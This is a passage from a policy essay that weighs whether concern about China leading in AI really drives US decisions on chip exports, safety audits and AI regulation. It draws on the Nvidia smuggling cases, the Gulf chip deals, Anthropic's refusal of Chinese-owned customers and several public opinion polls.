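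On December 3, the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines. By December 31, each company must have an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and have hired an outside auditor, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). In January, the companies are to set standards for their controls and begin board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Companies face no penalty for missing a deadline.

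The new arrangements leave the public dependent on what the companies and the government choose to disclose. Under an order Trump signed on June 2, officials review frontier models through a voluntary process. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked him on September 9 to publish the rules for these reviews. The groups welcomed the reviews but objected to a confidential process that would give the government early access to the most capable models.

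The rivalry argument explains why the administration chose audits over a slowdown, since audits reduce the US lead very little, but not why the audits are voluntary. Mandatory audits would take about as long as voluntary ones, and would also apply to a company that changed its mind. Opponents of legislation can reply that Congress seldom stops at what companies have already agreed to, and that a bad law is much harder to correct than a bad voluntary standard. But these are general arguments against regulating a fast-moving technology, and would apply even if China had no AI industry.

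### Opposite policies from the same premise

People who agree that China must not lead have recommended opposite policies on almost every question.

| Question | A reason to do it because of China | A reason not to do it because of China |
|---|---|---|
| Slow frontier AI? | Amodei: chip controls can protect the lead while safety work catches up | Trump: a slowdown would squander the lead |
| Pass a federal AI law? | Yang: other countries will adopt AI they can trust | Johnson: a hurried law would lose the race |
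| Require frontier companies to protect their models? | Weber: adversaries could steal them | Opponents of SB 1047: the wider bill would weaken American companies |
| Sell advanced chips to China? | Huang: Chinese developers will stay dependent on American technology | Amodei: China will have more compute |

The disagreement is about how policies would affect Chinese AI development, not whether a Chinese lead would be bad. Huang and Amodei, for example, disagree about whether a ban on chip sales would hold Chinese developers back or help Huawei replace American suppliers. Speeches about authoritarianism cannot settle this, but evidence about Chinese chip production could help.

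Policies that protect the lead have an important advantage over the others because they act on China directly. A chip that never reaches a Chinese data centre cannot train a model there. A safety rule affects the lead indirectly, because it has to delay an American company long enough for a Chinese one to catch up. People who cite China against a safety rule therefore need at least a rough estimate of the delay, but they have rarely offered one in the American decisions since 2021.

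The vaguest form of the argument can be applied to the most issues. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that if Chinese developers could train on any data while American companies could not use copyrighted works, "the race for AI is effectively over". This may have been a reasonable point about access to data, but it shows how fear of tyranny can be invoked in a dispute between a software company and novelists over copyright.

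### Europe and Britain

European governments have also delayed or softened AI rules, mainly for economic reasons. The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024. Its rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing borrowers, were due to apply in August 2026. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on parts of the law. That November, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery.

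The Commission's reasons were that technical standards were late and that companies needed simpler rules to compete. Officials often said Europe's AI industry had fallen behind those of China and the United States, but they seldom argued that a delay would stop the CCP from shaping the future. Some worried at least as much about depending on American technology companies, which proponents of the rivalry argument would consider the safe choice.

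In 2024, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 its government had not introduced a bill. The Guardian reported that ministers were waiting partly to stay in step with the Trump administration and to avoid discouraging AI companies from investing. Ministers presented their AI plan of January 2025 mainly as a way to raise growth and improve public services. Officials did raise national security when Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration, complaining that it did not address the subject well enough. But in 2023 an earlier British government had invited China to its own AI safety summit, arguing that a serious strategy had to involve all the leading AI powers.

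Europe and Britain have no lead in frontier AI to lose, which probably explains much of the difference. A European rule that slows a European company does not put China in the lead, because American companies would still be ahead. A European politician who feared a Chinese lead could still oppose rules that burden American companies, as Vance asked, but few have defended delaying rules on those grounds. The European record suggests that governments soften AI rules for ordinary commercial reasons whether or not they can point to an authoritarian rival.

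### China's own rules

American opponents of regulation fear that China will take the lead in AI, yet Chinese developers face stricter legal duties than American ones in several respects. Since 2022, companies have had to register influential recommendation algorithms with the government. Rules on deepfakes followed in January 2023 and rules on generative AI that August. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. A Chinese chatbot must also pass checks on its training data and political tests before its public release.

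The rules have caused delays. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, after the government had approved it. Chinese officials have also weakened rules they thought would hold back the industry. The draft rules of April 2023 would have required developers to ensure that training data were true and accurate, which is nearly impossible for text from the internet. The final version instead required them to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and it exempted research and products that were not open to the Chinese public.

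Chinese companies nevertheless narrowed the gap with American ones while following these rules. Qi cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the difference in performance between the two countries' best models at 2.7 per cent. JPMorgan analysts wrote that open-weight models released that summer by Moonshot and Z.ai came close to the best American ones. This is good evidence against the view that any compulsory test before release would make a country lose the race. American companies that voluntarily accept outside auditors still have lighter obligations than their Chinese competitors.

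The comparison is limited because China might have advanced faster without its rules, and distillation has helped its companies catch up. Chinese law also mostly covers the content AI services provide to the public, while the government's guidance on loss of control is voluntary. China's experience therefore suggests that rules about releasing models do little to weaken a country's position, but it is a poor guide to how much limits on training would weaken it.

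In 2026, the Group of 20 countries, including China and Russia, unanimously endorsed non-binding American principles that favour light regulation and no new regulatory agencies. The Chinese government could sign without changing its licensing system, because it already has an agency that decides which chatbots the public may use.

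## Whether the concern drives policy or justifies it

In May 2026, Trump cancelled the signing of an order on testing new AI models hours before the ceremony. He told reporters, "We're leading China," and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Two weeks later he issued a similar order that cut the voluntary testing period before a model's release from 90 days to 30, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The American lead can't have changed much in two weeks, so either the shorter period removed most of the danger to that lead, or he had decided for some other reason.

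Politicians choose reasons that persuade people, so their stated reasons are weak evidence of why they act. Suppose a politician who fears a Chinese lead would cite it against a safety rule 90 per cent of the time, and one who just dislikes regulation would cite it 75 per cent of the time. Hearing the argument then multiplies the odds that the politician is sincere by only 1.2 (0.9 ÷ 0.75). Giving up something valuable to keep AI from China is stronger evidence. If half of the sincere politicians would do this and only 5 per cent of the others would, seeing one do it multiplies the odds by ten.

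Private statements are somewhat better evidence of motive than public ones. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an Axios column in which journalists recalled background conversations with Joe Biden's senior officials. The journalists described them as "unusually blunt in private" that keeping China from winning in AI mattered more than anything else. But the officials were still talking to journalists, whom they had reasons to impress.

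A better test is whether governments and companies will make sacrifices to keep advanced AI from authoritarian states, as they should if fear of authoritarian AI drives policy. Those that won't may still be sincere, because people with the same fear can disagree about what would hold China back. Governments also keep valuable technology from rivals whose politics they don't mind, so a willingness to make sacrifices doesn't prove that they fear authoritarianism.

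### Selling chips to China

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had weakened to comply with earlier export controls. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. The administration had imposed a large cost on one of America's most valuable companies, as Biden had with his 2022 controls, which suggests that fear of authoritarian AI was driving policy at this point.

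In July 2025, the Trump administration reversed its decision to restrict sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the reversal to a trade deal under which China would again export rare-earth magnets, which American factories need for cars and weapons. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from these sales.

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance, if the government received a 25 per cent cut. The same day, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network smuggling H100s and H200s to China. A federal prosecutor said that "the country that controls these chips will control AI technology". Three days later, Trump signed the order against state AI laws, having cited the race with China to justify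 it.

The administration's defenders say that selling chips is a way to hold China back. If Chinese developers build on Nvidia's chips and software, Huawei loses the customers it needs to improve its own. The H200 was also a generation behind Nvidia's best chips, and a Commerce Department rule issued in January 2026 limited sales to China to half the number sold in the United States. Chinese officials gave this defence some support when they discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips, which suggests that they too thought the sales would hurt Chinese chipmakers.

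But the defence does not explain all the details. If selling H20s weakened China, the United States should have wanted to sell them anyway, and would not have needed magnets in return. A fee of 25 per cent also makes the chips less attractive to the buyers whom the policy is supposed to make dependent. The simplest explanation is that the administration saw the chips as valuable to China and was willing to trade them for other things. The United States has a serious interest in magnets, so this wasn't necessarily a bad bargain. But it does mean that the fear of Chinese AI was one consideration among several, even though Bessent later said that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

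The timing of the tighter chip restrictions, just before the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, fits either concern about authoritarian AI or a wish for something to bargain with.

### Servers that reached China anyway

A ban on sales achieves little without enforcement. In March 2026, federal prosecutors brought a $2.5 billion case over Supermicro servers, in which the accused allegedly used fake equipment to deceive an American inspector (Choudhury, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*, 2026). In August, Taiwan indicted nine people for allegedly forging documents to hide illegal exports. They reportedly included a senior Nvidia manager (Slashdot, *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China*, 2026). A contractor in the American case had pleaded guilty by October, according to Prior's *Super Micro Computer (NASDAQ* (2026). Federal authorities have also arrested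 a Californian businessman in a separate case over $300 million in servers (Law360, *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*).

These prosecutions show that the Justice Department takes the controls seriously, but they cost the government little, and the sums involved show how much got through. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls on every kind of product for the Commerce Department, had a budget of about $191 million in 2025, less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case. A government that feared a Chinese lead above everything else could have afforded many more inspectors.

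Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of anyone diverting AI chips. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). This was the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were reaching China illegally, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Two days before the Senate hearing, he had answered questions from House members for more than 11 hours. The House committees counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know" (PBS News, *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall*, 2026).

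Huang (2026) defends Nvidia in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, writing that he believes the company never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. Nvidia has created the post of chief compliance officer and developed software to detect smuggling, but he wrote that no company can stop smuggling alone. A Justice Department official has said there is no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

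Nvidia can obey the law and still have little reason to look hard for smugglers, because it is paid for a chip wherever the chip ends up. In 2025 it campaigned against proposals to build remote shut-off switches into its chips, arguing with some justification that hackers could exploit them. Huang told the senators that "America must win the global AI competition" and argued that this requires the world to build its AI on American technology. He shares Amodei's premise but uses it to support a policy that would bring Nvidia more customers.

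The senators were harder on Huang than the administration had been on exports. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, called the affair a "huge national security scandal", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Indignation at a hearing also takes little commitment, and passing the chip-control bills that Amodei supports would be better evidence that the concern drives policy.

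### Data centres for Gulf monarchies

China is both a rival and an authoritarian state, so US policy toward it can't show whether Washington worries more about rivalry or authoritarianism. The Gulf monarchies are a useful comparison because they are authoritarian but friendly to the United States. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy. The United Arab Emirates bans political parties, and its government has used spyware and hired hackers against dissidents.

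In May 2025, Trump cancelled a Biden rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world, including the Gulf. While touring the region that month, he announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The campus could eventually draw five gigawatts of power, which would make it one of the largest in the world. The Emirati company G42 is building it, and OpenAI was to be among the first users. That November, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips.

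David Sacks and other defenders of selling American chips to the two Gulf monarchies argued that a refusal would have sent the monarchies to Huawei. American companies were to operate much of the equipment, and G42 had already removed Chinese hardware from its systems to satisfy Washington. Defenders can also say that neither monarchy could lead the world in AI, so selling them chips doesn't create the danger that the rivalry argument describes.

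That answer is reasonable for the argument's second claim, about shaping the world, but not for the first. If AI helps authoritarian rulers watch and suppress their people, it will also help the rulers who are friendly to Washington. Washington accepted this in exchange for investment and influence, and few people who warn about Chinese surveillance have objected on behalf of Emirati dissidents. The Gulf deals are therefore the best evidence that rivalry with China drives policy more than fear of authoritarian AI does.

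The chip deals may also have had a private motive. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that investors backed by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who chairs G42, had agreed to buy 49 per cent of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company for $500 million shortly before the 2025 inauguration. The White House denied any conflict of interest, and no public evidence shows that the investment influenced the deals.

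### A company that turned customers away

Anthropic is the clearest example of a company giving up revenue for its position. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies more than half owned by Chinese firms, wherever they operate. Amodei later said that cutting off firms linked to the CCP had cost several hundred million dollars in revenue. That was a substantial loss for a company whose sales were then running at about $5 billion a year.

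Anthropic also risked offending Nvidia, a supplier that had agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in the company. Two months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei compared selling H200 chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

Sceptics say Anthropic has a commercial motive, because Chinese customers might distil its models and become competitors, and chip controls hold those competitors back. Sacks has accused Anthropic of frightening people to get rules that would burden smaller companies. A competitive motive plausibly explains its support for chip controls. It is a less convincing reason to turn away all Chinese-owned customers, since most companies that pay for a chatbot have no plans to build one.

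Anthropic's caution has limits as well. In July 2025, Wired published a memo in which Amodei told employees that the company would seek money from Gulf states, although this would probably enrich dictators. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle for a business. He distinguished taking a monarchy's money from building its data centres, which he still thought dangerous. The distinction is real, because a shareholder doesn't get to run the models, but a company that needs a government's money will find it harder to criticise that government.

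### Who profits from speed

Developers of AI models gain from lighter rules because testing and reporting cost money and delay products. Chipmakers, cloud companies and their investors gain whenever anyone builds faster. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how executives promoted the rivalry argument. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which sold AI services to the military, attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day bought a full-page ad in The Washington Post to tell the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen had already written, in an essay against safety regulation, that the greatest risk of AI was Chinese dominance.

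The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, found companies using the argument beyond safety, to oppose antitrust and privacy rules and to seek public money for AI. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, both the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell spoke of beating China, while Sam Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Gilad Abiri quotes them in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) to show how fear of falling behind has become a standard argument against rules in both parties.

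Companies then put money into elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes state AI laws, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges from Andreessen's firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. Meta committed tens of millions of dollars to its own groups. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports safety rules and export controls.

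A company's view of the Chinese threat often matches its place in the market. In late 2025 Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their products to American buyers before Chinese ones. Microsoft, which buys scarce chips, supported the bill, and Amazon, another buyer, reportedly did too. Nvidia, which sells the chips, opposed it.

The rivalry argument can be true even if the people making it benefit from it. Whether China would overtake the United States during a pause depends on chips, talent and copying, not on who raises the question. A speaker's interest is a reason to check a claim more carefully, especially when the speaker gives no figures. Such interests also explain why people hear some arguments so often. A sound argument that nobody profits from may get little publicity, so how often politicians and companies mention China is no guide to how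 strong the argument is.

An argument that goes against the speaker's interest deserves more weight. *Do External Threats Increase Bipartisanship in the United States?*, a political science paper, argues that a president from a party known for a softer foreign policy is more credible when he warns about China, because he has more to lose by doing so. By that standard, Anthropic's refusal of Chinese-owned customers deserves more weight than Huang's case for selling chips or Wang's advertisement. Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown also went against his interest, although his company would have benefited if its competitors slowed down more than it did.

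### What Americans choose when they have to choose

If voters wanted faster AI because they feared China, politicians who cite China could be representing them. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 per cent of 2,000 Americans surveyed rated their concern about a Chinese lead in AI at 6 or more out of 10. People who knew more about AI were no more worried, which suggests that the concern is about China in general.

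Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43 per cent of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead in developing AI. The figure was 54 per cent among Republicans and 34 per cent among Democrats. Of all respondents, 12 per cent thought the United States was more advanced than China, and 36 per cent thought China was more advanced. Some people who tell pollsters they would risk the American lead may therefore believe the United States has already lost it.

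When pollsters offer a choice between safety and speed, respondents usually favour safety. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a 2025 Gallup poll that asked about a slower pace without mentioning China. A 2024 poll of 1,040 people, published by TIME, did mention China. It was conducted by the AI Policy Institute, which favours a cautious approach. America's New Majority Project, a Republican-aligned polling group, asked the same question before and after raising the possibility of a Chinese lead.

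| Poll | Cautious option | Fast option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep safety rules, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2024 | Use the American lead to impose safety limits on every country | Build powerful AI fast to gain a decisive advantage over China | 50% to 23% |
| America's New Majority Project, before raising China | Limit rapid AI development | Allow rapid AI development | 66% to 19% |
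| The same, after raising China | Limit AI development | Develop AI as quickly as possible | 50% to 33% |

In an April 2026 poll of 2,702 registered voters, a majority wanted stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Republicans were less keen than Democrats, but more of them supported the rules than opposed them.

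Respondents can also find an argument convincing without changing their minds. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (August 2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, describes a survey that gave 1,202 adults arguments from both sides. Afterwards, 79 per cent wanted the government to require tests for AI that makes important decisions about people. The arguments against testing, printed in the questionnaire *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covered innovation, cost and bureaucracy but did not mention China. A question about a treaty banning autonomous weapons came closer to the rivalry argument. Most respondents found the argument that such limits could help America's enemies convincing, but 74 per cent still favoured the treaty.

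In a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 per cent, depending on which of eight wordings was used. None of the results suggests that voters are pushing politicians to drop safety rules because of China.

### Whether mentioning China changes minds

The before-and-after poll is the best evidence that the concern drives policy. The cautious side's advantage fell from 47 points to 17 after respondents considered a Chinese lead. But everyone in the poll heard about China, so there was no comparison group. Some people may have changed their answer because they took being asked again as a hint that they should. The polling group doesn't state how many people it polled, and the second question differed slightly from the first.

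Nobody appears to have published a proper experiment, which would mention China to a random half of the sample and then ask everyone about the same safety rule. The nearest is a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, which appears in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. They randomly assigned people to read an article saying that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, that an arms race could cause a catastrophic war, or that AI should serve all of humanity. A control group read no article.

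Respondents were then asked about military AI and cooperation with China. The message about staying ahead did little to change their views. The warning about war, which quoted Elon Musk, produced a 27 per cent drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. The experiment is old and concerned weapons instead of safety rules. All respondents had also just read that an arms race was beginning, so even the control group was thinking about China.

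A larger and more recent experiment left China out. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 people for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes blocking state AI laws. They randomly varied a candidate's party and position on AI. Voters preferred candidates who would make companies liable for harming children, and Trump voters in several Republican states turned against candidates who would override state laws. When the same respondents read an unattributed quotation from Sacks about removing red tape to help American companies win, 35 per cent agreed and 21 per cent disagreed.

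People who worry about China do not necessarily want to race. In focus groups that the polling firm Engagious held in July and August 2026, some conservative men feared that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself, but most of them supported a binding international agreement (Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026)). A May 2026 poll of 750 Republican voters, commissioned by a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, found 77 per cent in favour of Trump negotiating an AI agreement with China and 9 per cent against (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026)). For people who fear China but support an agreement, the crux is claim five, on whether a joint slowdown is possible.

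### The November 2026 midterms

The midterm elections tested these opinions imperfectly. In January, 81 per cent of voters polled in competitive House districts said they wanted guardrails, while 8 per cent wanted no regulation (AI Policy Institute's *New Polling*). Leading the Future had said that laws like one sponsored by Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress, would let China win. Yet its early advertisements against him attacked his former employer's work for the immigration authorities. The group's strategists presumably thought this would turn more voters against him than the argument about China.

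Democrats won both houses in the 2026 midterms. Candidates from both parties had campaigned on AI, but mostly on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis in the newsletter Transformer, concluded that AI decided few contests outside some local races and ballot measures. The industry's campaign groups did poorly and those supporting safety did well.

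The result shows that supporting AI rules hurt candidates less than opponents had hoped. It does not show that voters rejected the rivalry argument, since few candidates made it central and most people were voting on other things. Politicians who still cite China against AI rules are probably not trying to please voters. They may believe the argument, or they may have donors and colleagues who want the same policy for other reasons.

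### Telling a motive from an excuse

The best way to tell whether fear of a Chinese lead drives a person's policy or justifies it is to compare their positions on chips and on safety rules. Someone who fears a Chinese lead enough to reject a testing law, which would shorten the American lead by days or weeks, should be much more alarmed by selling China advanced chips. Biden's officials restricted chips at a cost to American companies, and Amodei turned away customers and criticised an investor. Both acted as people with this fear would, and neither concluded that the United States should avoid safety rules.

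The Trump administration's record is consistent with a weaker version of the fear. It prosecuted smugglers and sometimes tightened the controls, which a government indifferent to Chinese AI would have had little reason to do, but it also relaxed them for trade and revenue. When it cited China as a reason to oppose state laws and a slowdown, it was supporting what its allies in the industry already wanted, and it gave up nothing by doing so. A sincere fear, a dislike of regulation or both could explain its use of that argument, and the public record cannot show how much each contributed.

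Two people in one administration can have different motives for the same decision. Officials who approved the H200 sales may have believed Huang's theory of dependence, wanted the 25 per cent share of the revenue or hoped for a better trade deal. Internal memos comparing these reasons would be far better evidence than speeches, but they are unlikely to become public for years.
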